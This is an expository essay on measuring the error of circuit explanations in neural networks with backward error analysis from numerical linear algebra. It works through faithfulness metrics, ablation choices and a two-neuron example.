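# Backward error analysis as a measure of error in circuit explanations of neural networks

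## Circuit explanations and the numerical analyst's view of error

Backward error analysis measures the error in an approximate answer by how far the original problem would have to change for that answer to be exactly right. James Wilkinson developed and popularised the method in the 1950s and 1960s in numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with approximate computation.

A circuit explanation is a much newer idea, from research into the inner workings of neural networks. It is the claim that a small part of a network accounts for some behaviour of the whole, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. The small part rarely reproduces the network's output exactly, so a circuit is also an approximation. Researchers mostly measure its error by comparing its output with the network's. A numerical analyst would call this the forward error, and would also want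 to know the backward error.

### What a circuit leaves out

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights fixed by training, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers a layer produces on a particular input are its activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately.

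Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the computation behind a behaviour, consisting of a few units and the connections through which they influence one another. Researchers test a circuit by running the full network while overwriting the activations outside the circuit, a procedure called ablation. Arora and colleagues overwrite each outside unit's activation with its average over a dataset, while other researchers use zeros or activations from a different input, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes. On short sentences such as "The parents are", about 200 MLP neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. The circuit omits the small contribution of the remaining neurons.

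Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual explanation, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to undo this overlap. It approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. The sum misses part of the vector, and researchers who build circuits from these features often put this unexplained part in an "error node".

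A transcoder uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced the method to approximate an MLP layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. According to a preliminary note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability reports from the AI company Anthropic, this greatly helped circuit analysis because features now interact linearly, which removes the need for crude approximations to trace their interactions through nonlinear functions. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with transcoders and traces circuits in the resulting "replacement model".

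These substitutes are fairly rough. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that, for a chess network, every replacement layer had an average error below 0.3 times the average size of the output it was imitating and captured more than 60% of the variance. That may be good enough for finding readable features, but it is a very large error for anyone used to working to ten decimal places. A circuit inside a replacement model has two sources of error, the transcoders' inaccuracy and the features that the researcher left out of the diagram.

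### Wilkinson's twelve equations

In *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, Wilkinson (1970) described the first time he got an approximate answer that was much more accurate than he had reason to expect. During the Second World War, at the Armament Research Department in Britain, he had to solve twelve linear equations in twelve unknowns on a desk calculator. He chose Gaussian elimination, which uses one equation to remove an unknown from the others, repeats this until one equation in one unknown remains, and then works back to find the rest. He carried out the calculation to ten decimal places.

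By the last step, the coefficient of the remaining unknown had shrunk so much that it began with four zeros after the decimal point. It had only about six meaningful figures left, so the answer derived from it, and everything computed from that answer, could hardly have more than six correct figures. Wilkinson considered writing the results to six figures. He kept all ten, though he knew this was absurd, because people who use a desk machine make fewer mistakes when they stick to a routine.

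Then he checked his answers by substituting them into the original equations. He began with the twelfth, since he had used the first to compute one of the unknowns. Its left-hand side agreed with the given right-hand side to ten figures. He thought this was a coincidence, but the other eleven equations agreed as well. The fit was as good as if he had rounded the true answers to ten places. He told his superior that he had "the exact solution" to a set of equations whose right-hand side differed from the given one only in the tenth figure.

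Something similar happened after the war at the National Physical Laboratory, where many mathematicians expected elimination to be hopelessly unstable. Published bounds suggested that the error could grow like 4ⁿ for n equations. Wilkinson, Leslie Fox, Eric Goodwin and Alan Turing used elimination to solve a system of eighteen equations, and again their solution satisfied the equations to about ten decimals. After a refinement step, they were convinced that the first solution had almost six correct figures.

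It would be neat if backward error analysis had followed at once, and people often tell the story that way. The numerical analysts Hammarling and Higham correct it. Wilkinson first used the technique on small programs for finding the zeros of polynomials, on the early computer PILOT ACE, and by his own account it did not occur to him to try it on Gaussian elimination. He recognised it as a general tool while computing eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a vector x that A merely stretches, so that Ax = λx for some number λ. Wilkinson's computed x and λ left a small remainder r = Ax − λx. If x has length 1, a line of algebra gives

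(A − r xᵀ) x = Ax − r = λx,

so the computed pair is exactly right for the matrix A − r xᵀ, and this matrix differs from A by an amount of the same size as r. From there he could ask of almost any calculation which problem it had solved exactly, and how far that problem lay from the one he had meant to solve. He did not claim to be first. He credited John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine with the earliest such analysis, in a 1947 paper on inverting matrices.

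### The vocabulary of error

Two equations are enough to reproduce Wilkinson's surprise and to fix the terms. Take

x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ + 1.0001x₂ = 2.0001.

The true solution is (1, 1). Suppose that someone offers (2, 0) instead.

The forward error is the distance between the approximate answer and the true one. Here it equals the length of the true solution, so the relative error is 100%.

The residual is what remains when we substitute the approximate answer into the exact equations. The first equation balances exactly, and the second is off by 0.0001. *From smoothed analysis to backward error* (2026) defines the relative residual as the residual as a fraction of the right-hand side, which is about 0.000035 here.

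The backward error is the size of the smallest change to the data that makes the approximate answer exactly right. Changing 2.0001 to 2 is enough to make (2, 0) a true solution, so the backward error is tiny although the answer is terrible. For a general function f with input x and approximate output ŷ, Nick Higham's short guide *What Is Backward Error?* writes it as

η(ŷ) = min { ε : ŷ = f(x + Δx), ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε‖x‖ },

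where the double bars measure length. Many changes Δx may produce ŷ, and the definition takes the smallest. Sometimes no permitted change does, and then the backward error does not exist.

The condition number is the largest factor by which a small relative change in the data can grow in the output. It depends on the problem, not on the method used to solve it. For these two equations it is about 40,000, because they describe two almost parallel lines, and a slight shift in either line moves the crossing point a long way. As a rule of thumb, the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error. If we treat the right-hand side as the data, this gives a limit of about 40,000 × 0.000035 = 1.4, and the actual relative error is 1. Wilkinson's twelve equations were also sensitive to small changes in the data, but less so.

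Truncation error comes from dropping terms of an exact expression, as when someone computes eˣ from the first few terms of its infinite series. Most backward error analysis deals with rounding, but Higham notes in his guide that it can also describe truncation errors. Analyzing circuits requires this second use because researchers make circuits by discarding whole terms, not by rounding.

Forward and backward error are unrelated to the forward and backward passes of a neural network, which compute its output and its gradients. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn about this clash of names in a footnote to *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*.

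### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to work through by hand makes all of these quantities visible. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ + 0.25h₂

The proposed circuit keeps h₁ and ablates h₂ by setting it to zero, so its output is 2h₁. Someone who looked only at the output weights might well propose this circuit, since h₁ has eight times the weight of h₂. We test it on two inputs.

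| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Network output | Circuit output | Forward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 (5.9%) |
| B = (3, −2) | 1 | 5 | 3.25 | 2 | 1.25 (38%) |

The dropped term 0.25h₂ is the truncation error, and it accounts for the whole gap between the explanation and the network on both inputs. The term is small on A. On B, the omitted neuron is five times as active as the one in the circuit, and the explanation leaves out more than a third of the output.

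### The network as the exact problem

Formally, we can treat evaluating the network as the exact problem and the circuit's output as an approximate solution. On input A, the problem is to evaluate the network at (3, 1). The true answer is 8.5, and the circuit outputs 8. The backward error is then the size of the smallest change to the data that makes the full network output exactly 8.

The analyst must choose what counts as data, though, and could choose the input (3, 1), the activations (4, 2), or the weights. If the weights may change, setting the 0.25 to zero makes the circuit exactly right on every input, and a change like this is always available. But it only restates what the circuit deletes, and calling it small needs an argument. Numerical analysts call a backward error structured when they allow only changes of a stated kind, such as deleting given connections.

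Circuit researchers are also in a different position from Wilkinson. He did not know the true solution, so he had to rely on the residual, whereas anyone with access to a network can run it and get the true output. And because a network is a formula to evaluate rather than an equation to solve, the residual of the circuit's output on A is 8 − 8.5, which is the same as the forward error. A backward error for circuits must therefore be useful for another reason, probably that it turns a gap in the output into a distance between inputs or between networks, which a researcher can compare with differences that already seem harmless. Whether explanations ought to meet that standard is partly a philosophical question. The rule of thumb also works well for errors as small as Wilkinson's, which were in the tenth decimal place, but it is much less dependable for a gap of 38%.

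Still, the comparison has a precedent in computer science. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) treats backward error as a way to compare two programs, by checking whether they behave alike on inputs that are close but not identical. A large backward error suggests that the programs are not closely related. A network and its circuit are both programs, so they can be compared in this way.

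### What researchers have published

Numerical analysts have studied backward error for whole neural networks. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, look for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier produce a chosen output, and point out that this is both a backward error problem and an adversarial attack problem. They build on earlier work by Théo Beuzeville and co-authors. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, let the weights change as well as the input, and bound the backward error caused by low-precision arithmetic. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, change only the weights. They prove an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer that gives a chosen output, provided that the layers after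 it are invertible near the values in question. That output could be a circuit's, but Evans and Tanner choose outputs that change a classification, because they are interested in how compressing a network can trigger hidden behaviour.

Interpretability researchers have borrowed other theories of error. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines "circuit error" as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree, which is a forward error. *TensorLens* (2026) bounds the forward error of a linearised transformer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat the search for circuits as statistical estimation and study its variance.

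The most closely related work may be on certification. *Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with circuits that change when the examples used to find them change, and cites a method by Hadad and co-authors that certifies a fixed circuit's faithfulness under small changes to the input. That method checks that a circuit that matches the network still matches it after such changes, whereas a backward error measures how far a mismatch is from the nearest match.

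As of 6 December 2026, no published method appears to compute a backward error for a circuit. This is less surprising given how little researchers in the two fields read each other's work. In *The semantics and epistemology of accuracy + the epistemology of computational error*, Fillion (2023) similarly complained that philosophers of machine learning pay too little attention to eight decades of numerical practice. The definitions are standard and the theorems about networks have been published, but applying them to a circuit is new, so any backward error for the two-neuron network has to be worked out by hand from the definitions.

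## Forward error: what faithfulness scores already measure

Researchers may lack a backward error for circuits, but they have many forward errors, which they call faithfulness scores. Some are percentages, and others are numbers with no upper limit. The scores differ in how they measure the gap between the circuit's output and the full model's output, what they divide it by, how they average it over inputs, and what they substitute for the parts of the model outside the circuit. Changing one of these choices can make a good circuit look bad.

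### Three formulas for one gap

For every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, a language model computes a raw score called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the network's probabilities p_M with the circuit's probabilities p_C:

D(p_M ‖ p_C) = Σ p_M(t) log [p_M(t) / p_C(t)],

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when the probabilities match. Strictly speaking it is not a distance, because swapping the network and the circuit changes its value.

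The "logit difference recovered" uses only two tokens, a correct answer and an incorrect one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write it as

100 × (C_correct − C_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect),

where C and M stand for the circuit's logits and the network's. This is simply 100% plus the relative forward error with its sign kept. A circuit that scores 94% falls short by 6%, and one that scores 110% overshoots by 10%.

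The third formula subtracts a baseline first:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m measures performance on the task, usually by the logit difference, and ∅ is the empty circuit, the network with every component ablated. Since 1 − f equals (m(M) − m(C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), it is also a forward error, expressed as a fraction of the difference in performance between the whole network and the empty circuit. Arora and colleagues use f and pair it with a "completeness" score, which is the same ratio computed with the circuit ablated and the rest of the network left intact. Completeness should be close to 0, because ablating a circuit that accounts for the behaviour should remove most of that behaviour.

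The two-neuron network shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose its output y is the difference between two tokens' logits, and set the omitted neuron h₂ to zero as before.

| Measure | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Relative error | 5.9% | 38.5% |
| Logit difference recovered | 94.1% | 61.5% |
| KL divergence | 0.00003 | 0.042 |
| Same preferred token? | Yes | Yes |

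The absolute gap is 2.5 times as large on B as on A, but the KL divergence is about 1,400 times as large. On A the network is almost certain of its answer, so changing a logit by half a unit hardly changes the probabilities. If only the top-ranked token matters, the circuit makes no error on either input. A numerical analyst would regard these rows as different norms, or ways of measuring size, and would expect an author to say which one a claim refers to.

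Rounding can also make KL divergence infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this happened when some of a small model's tiny probabilities were rounded to exactly zero. The standard fix is to compute log probabilities directly from the logits.

The score also depends on how we average over inputs. Under zero ablation, dividing the circuit's average output by the network's gives 85%, whereas averaging the two percentages in the table gives 78%. Mean ablation sets h₂ to its average, 3.5, on both inputs, so the circuit outputs 8.875 on A and 2.875 on B. The errors are +0.375 and −0.375, so the average error is zero even though the circuit is wrong on both inputs.

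The normalised ratio is then undefined if m is the raw output. With both neurons at their means, the empty circuit outputs 5.875 on every input. This is also the average output of the circuit and of the network, so the ratio of averages is 0/0. Researchers avoid this by letting the sign of m depend on the correct answer. If a high output is correct on A and a low one is correct on B, the ratio becomes 3/2.625, or 114%. The circuit's outputs on A and B differ by more than the network's because the neuron left out of the circuit is more active on the input with the lower output.

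### MIB and the area under the curve

A larger circuit usually has a smaller error, so a single score means little without the circuit's size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, deal with this by scoring the method that finds circuits instead of any one circuit. In their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections (its edges) up to all of them. They compute f for each circuit C_k, where k is the proportion of edges it contains, and then estimate two areas:

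CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve. It measures how well a method finds the parts that help with the task, so higher is better, even above f = 1. The integrated circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. It is the forward error averaged over circuit sizes, and its best value is 0. Mueller and colleagues separated the two because researchers had been using "faithfulness" to mean both how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the network's behavior.

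They estimate the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. As written, the formulas give equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size. Half the area therefore comes from circuits that contain more than half of the network, which hardly anyone would offer as an explanation, while circuits with at most 1% of the edges contribute about 1%. As a result, two methods that differ only in their smallest circuits can get nearly the same score. Randomly chosen circuits had CMD scores between 0.68 and 0.75. These values make sense, because the trapezoidal rule gives 0.75 to a method that recovers nothing until at least half of the edges are included.

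The benchmark also shows how much a score depends on the ablation. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, had a CMD of 0.03 on one GPT-2 task when it estimated the effect of swapping in activations from a contrasting input. Its CMD was 0.28 when it used average activations instead. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because they also used contrasting inputs to evaluate the circuits.

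### Choosing what replaces the missing parts

A circuit's output is undefined until we specify what the rest of the network does. Zero and mean ablation replace the activations outside the circuit with constants. Resample ablation replaces them with activations from another input, chosen at random or from a set of altered prompts. Counterfactual ablation uses activations from a near copy of the same input with the relevant detail, such as a name, changed. In the two-neuron network, the choice of ablation determines both the size and the direction of the error.

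| Value given to h₂ | Error on A | Error on B | Largest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.5 | −1.25 | 38.5% |
| Its mean, 3.5 | +0.375 | −0.375 | 11.5% |
| Its value on the other input | +0.75 | −0.75 | 23.1% |

Miller and colleagues looked for the same effect in real circuits. They list six choices an experimenter must make, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and whether to ablate at every position in the text. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same set of choices.

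Their main test used the best-known circuit in the field, which Kevin Wang and co-authors had found in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and co-authors had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. They had ablated whole components at particular positions, replacing each one's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names.

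Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Ablating single edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Ablating at every position lowered it, as did using resampled activations instead of averages, although the drop from resampling was statistically significant only for whole components. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name in those cases. The original claim was about particular edges at particular positions, and the test that matched it most closely gave a median score well over 100%.

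The score also depended on smaller details. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it was higher for one order of the names than for the other. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a much higher figure than dividing one average by another. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single one of these tests is the right one. Their example is a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr compiled from known code, so its workings were already known. It outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had tested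 three circuit-finding algorithms that used resampling against an answer key based on zero ablation, and concluded that the algorithms made mistakes. With a key based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice between edges and whole components can affect the score even more than the replacement value does. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. When they kept every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the edges the algorithm had selected. For the IOI circuit, however, the edge-level test had given the higher score, so no simple correction converts one kind of score into the other.

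### What optimal ablation corrects

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that ablation can do. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows how much a component matters, but an ordinary faithfulness score combines both.

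Their remedy is to replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_a(x), M(x))],

where M_a is the network with the component fixed at a, L measures the difference between two outputs, and E is the average over inputs. They prove that no other replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. The argument is short. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from those constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member.

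In practice they start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. On the IOI task, for the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their argument, the rest of the loss in each case is entirely spoofing. If so, most of the loss that the older tests measured on this task was a side effect of the test.

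The results for whole circuits support the same conclusion. With 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits under optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the best under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best under resampling. Optimal ablation also put the loss of hand-made circuits much closer to that of circuits found by algorithm. Under the older methods, an algorithm could find a smaller circuit with 84–85% less loss than the hand-made IOI circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

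Optimal ablation removes an arbitrary choice, but we still have to choose the norm. In the two-neuron network, setting h₂ to 3.5 minimizes the average squared error, while setting it to about 4.17 minimizes the larger of the two relative errors and makes both 6.4%. The constants are also fitted to data, so they are part of the explanation, and an author who reports the low error should report them too. Optimal ablation still averages over inputs, so a circuit can have a low expected loss and fail badly on a few of them.

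### The inputs where a circuit does worst

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for those inputs. They took three published circuits: the IOI circuit, one that completes a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"), and one that supplies the next parameter name in the description of a Python function ("docstring"). For each circuit they drew 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 altered ones, used every altered input to ablate every ordinary one, and computed the KL divergence for all million pairs.

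| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Largest KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the means are large. If the logarithms are natural, a KL of 5.15 means that the circuit typically gives the network's likely tokens about 1/170 of the probability that the network gives them. The KL is much higher in the worst cases. Many of the worst IOI inputs involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, which led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. An average over all objects would hide this pattern. The greater-than circuit did better, and its top prediction matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

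Some of this error probably comes from the test. In the original IOI data, an input and its altered version differed only in the names. Here the object and the place could also differ, which allows more spoofing. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same altered input, and its parameter named "file" carried over into the answer.

Sampling can bound a percentile, but unlike a proved bound, it cannot rule out a worse case. If n independent samples are sorted from smallest to largest, the value at position (p + ε)n, rounded up, is at least as large as the true percentile p with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nε²). This formula is conservative, since with ε = 0.01 it requires 14,979 samples to bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, while the exact calculation requires only 1,282. The million pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 2,000 inputs, so uit de Bos and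 Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as only 1,000 samples. A few thousand runs of a network take little compute, so it is hard to defend reporting only the mean.

### Agreement on one input and agreement as a function

Even with the norm and the ablation fixed, a score depends on which prompts are in the test set. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates this effect by bootstrapping, which makes new test sets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement. It measures how far apart two scores of the same circuit can be by chance, and the median was 5.6 percentage points. A difference of two or three points between circuits may therefore be due to chance.

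The search for circuits is even less stable. Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each of three tasks and three models, and reran the search on each. The overlap between circuits averaged 0.561 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap is low partly because an edge's effect varies from input to input. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, and for the usual gradient estimate it often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

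Wu and colleagues reduced this instability with a better way of scoring edges. They also looked at why one circuit can score well on most sentences and very badly on a few. They measured the unfaithfulness |1 − f| on each sentence, using the effect of changing a contrasting input into the real one. On one sentence the unfaithfulness reached 20, so the error was twenty times the behaviour the circuit was meant to reproduce. But extreme scores like this usually came from sentences on which the network's effect was close to zero, so they were mostly the result of dividing by a very small number. The absolute gap between the circuit's effect and the network's tended to be larger where the network's effect was larger.

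Numerical software has long dealt with this problem by accepting an error if it is below a fixed amount plus a fraction of the true value. Wu and colleagues instead recommend adding up the effects over all inputs before dividing, so that sentences with tiny effects count for little. That works, but it lets positive and negative errors cancel, as they do in the two-neuron network. Adding up absolute values avoids both problems:

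error = Σ |m(M) − m(C)| / Σ |m(M) − m(∅)|.

With mean ablation, the two-neuron network then has an error of 0.75/5.25, or 14%, where the ratio of averages gave 0/0.

Another of their findings is harder to attribute to the formula. For the same sentence, a circuit with only 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while a larger one, which one would expect to do better, had about 80. Wu and colleagues explain that a circuit and a network are both functions, and two quite different functions can have the same value at one point. Adding edges may make the functions more similar overall while increasing the difference between them at that point.

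In the two-neuron network, both neurons equal 3.5 at the input (3.5, 0), so under mean ablation the circuit and the network both output exactly 7.875. The forward error is zero even though the circuit replaces h₂ with a constant. If x₁ rises by 1, the network outputs 10.125 and the circuit outputs 9.875.

To guard against lucky agreement, Wu and colleagues define a "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, the worst value for the circuit or any larger one that the same method finds. This still tests only one input, and a more direct check is to try the circuit on others. Wu and colleagues took a circuit they had found on one sentence about senators and used it on another sentence that also needed a plural verb, where it pushed the model towards the singular. They conclude that sentences with different structures use different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find.

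### Which faults belong to forward error itself

Most of these faults come from loose practice, and a numerical analyst would recognise them. Without any new theory, an author can state the norm and the ablation, take absolute values before averaging, give a high percentile as well as the mean, and say how much the score varies between samples.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares pairs of circuits of equal size, scoring each by its KL divergence on one set of prompts and by how often its answer matches the network's on another. Among circuits from four standard search methods, the one with the better KL score matched the network's answers less often in 13.2–24.4% of pairs. Both scores used resampling and both are forward errors, so these reversals reflect disagreement between two norms, plus some sampling noise. Among edited versions of a known greater-than circuit, switching the KL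 test to zero ablation raised the reversal rate from 4.4% to 53.4% of pairs, so picking the circuit with the better KL score was no better than picking at random.

Even with better practice, very different circuits can have the same forward error. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, a change of settings replaced a circuit of 28 edges with one of 10. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086, which works out to three shared edges, yet they disagreed with the network on 19% and 20% of inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar across 75 circuits and concluded that search algorithms pick from a family of interchangeable circuits. Any measure that depends only on outputs has this limitation, including backward error, unless the changes it allows depend on the circuit.

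Forward error also cannot distinguish a poor approximation from a sensitive problem. When Wilkinson solved his eighteen equations, elimination worked well, but the solution lost significant figures because the equations were sensitive. Similarly, a circuit may have a forward error of 38% either because it leaves out something important or because the network greatly magnifies a small discrepancy.

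## Backward error: the nearby input or network that the circuit fits exactly

Beuzeville and colleagues recommend using backward error to tell a poor approximation from a sensitive problem. For a neural network, the backward error depends on whether the input, the activations or the weights may change. All three calculations build on an old formula from numerical analysis for linear equations.

### The formula for linear equations

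Suppose that y is an approximate solution of Ax = b, and that both the matrix A and the right-hand side b may change. The backward error of y is

η(y) = min { ε : (A + ΔA)y = b + Δb, ‖ΔA‖ ≤ ε‖A‖, ‖Δb‖ ≤ ε‖b‖ },

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Finding this minimum looks like a search through all possible matrices, but Rigal and Gaches (1967), in *On the compatibility of a given solution with the data*, showed that the answer is simply

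η(y) = ‖r‖ / (‖A‖‖y‖ + ‖b‖), where r = b − Ay is the residual.

The proof is short. Rearranging the changed equation gives r = ΔA y − Δb, so ‖r‖ is at most ε(‖A‖‖y‖ + ‖b‖), and no smaller ε can work. It remains to find a change that reaches this limit. Higham and Higham (1992), in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems*, write one down. For ordinary Euclidean length it is

ΔA = α r yᵀ/‖y‖² and Δb = −(1 − α) r, with α = ‖A‖‖y‖ / (‖A‖‖y‖ + ‖b‖).

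This splits the residual between the matrix and the right-hand side. The change to the matrix is a column times a row, like the r xᵀ that Wilkinson found for eigenvectors.

For the two almost parallel lines, the bad solution (2, 0) has a residual of 0.0001. Since ‖A‖ and ‖y‖ are both about 2 and ‖b‖ is about 2.83, the backward error is about 0.000015, compared with 0.000035 when only the right-hand side could change. Letting more of the data change can lower a backward error but not raise it, so a backward error means little unless we know what could change.

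Backward error can be measured even when a system has no true solution from which to measure forward error. The equations x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ + x₂ = 2.0001 contradict each other, yet (1, 1) has a backward error of about 0.000018. *Towards Universal Convergence of Backward Error in Linear System Solvers* (2026) proves that one iterative method steadily reduces the backward error even on systems with no solution. It also shows that the residual is not always a good substitute for the backward error. On some systems the residual shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the condition number, while the rate for the backward error depends on it heavily, because the backward error formula divides by the length of the current approximation, which may grow slowly.

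### Changing the input

For a network F, an input x and a circuit output ŷ, the backward error in the input is

min { ‖Δx‖ : F(x + Δx) = ŷ },

which we can divide by ‖x‖ to get a relative error. In the two-neuron network, as long as both neurons are active, the output is 2.25x₁ + 1.75x₂. It changes fastest in the direction (2.25, 1.75), by √(2.25² + 1.75²) = 2.85 for each unit of distance. Closing the gap of 0.5 at A therefore takes a distance of 0.5/2.85 = 0.175, and closing the gap of 1.25 at B takes 0.439. The nearest matching inputs are about (2.86, 0.89) and (2.65, −2.27). Both neurons stay active all the way there, so these distances are exact.

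The backward errors are 5.5% of the input's length at A and 12.2% at B. The forward errors were 5.9% and 38%. The circuit's output at B is off by more than a third, but the network would give that output if its input moved by about an eighth of its length.

Larger networks are not linear over such distances. The usual approach is to approximate the network by its Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and take

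Δx = J⁺(ŷ − F(x)),

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which picks the shortest of the many solutions. In their search for adversarial images, Beerens and Higham take this formula from *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, the 2021 work by Beuzeville and co-authors. The better algorithms that Beerens and Higham tested take small steps and recompute the Jacobian after each one, and about 30 steps were enough.

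Beerens and Higham's main test network classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. It had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and was right 97% of the time. Minimising the Euclidean length of the change left smudges on the blank background, so they also measured each pixel's change relative to its own value, which numerical analysts call a componentwise error. Background pixels have the value zero, so only the ink could change. In one example, a 7 became an 8 through changes that might have come from a blotchy pen. For untargeted attacks, where any wrong digit will do, their Euclidean method found slightly smaller changes than DeepFool and projected gradient descent, two standard attacks. Any such search gives only an upper limit on the backward error, since a better one may find a closer input.

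Such attacks are a problem for judging circuits by their input backward error. Beerens and Higham found that realistic attacks were very likely to exist for any input. An attack succeeds with any output that ranks the chosen digit first, whereas backward error requires an input that makes the network produce the circuit's exact output, so the distance to that input may be longer. But in a fragile network, small changes to any input can produce a great many outputs, including those of bad circuits, so a bad circuit can still have a small backward error.

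A single linear score is enough to show how bad this can get. If the score is uᵀx, for weights u and input x, the formula in *What Is Backward Error?* gives an approximate value w a relative backward error of

|w − uᵀx| / (‖u‖‖x‖).

The empty circuit deletes everything and always outputs w = 0. Its backward error is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between u and x. For two random directions in n dimensions, this is typically about 1/√n, or 3.6% for an image of 784 pixels. Real weights and images are not random, but the example is still troubling because a circuit with nothing in it gets a better score than the sensible two-neuron circuit, which has a backward error of 5.5% on A.

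The two-neuron network is not fragile in this way. The opposite circuit, which keeps h₂ and deletes h₁, outputs 0.5 on A. The nearest input at which the network outputs 0.5 is 2.81 away from A, or 89% of the length of A. Input backward errors are therefore informative mainly when compared with those of other circuits in the same network, such as random ones of the same size.

An input's condition number only partly predicts how fragile the input is. Beerens and Higham tested this on 1,000 correctly classified images. Images with larger condition numbers tended to need smaller attacks, but the correlation was only −0.52, so the condition number accounted for about 27% of the variation. For the two ink-only algorithms, the correlations were −0.33 and −0.34. Beerens and Higham suggest that ink-only attacks need larger changes, over which the linear approximation is less accurate. Accounting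 for a circuit's forward error may require input changes at least as large, so dividing that error by a condition number can't replace a search for the nearest input.

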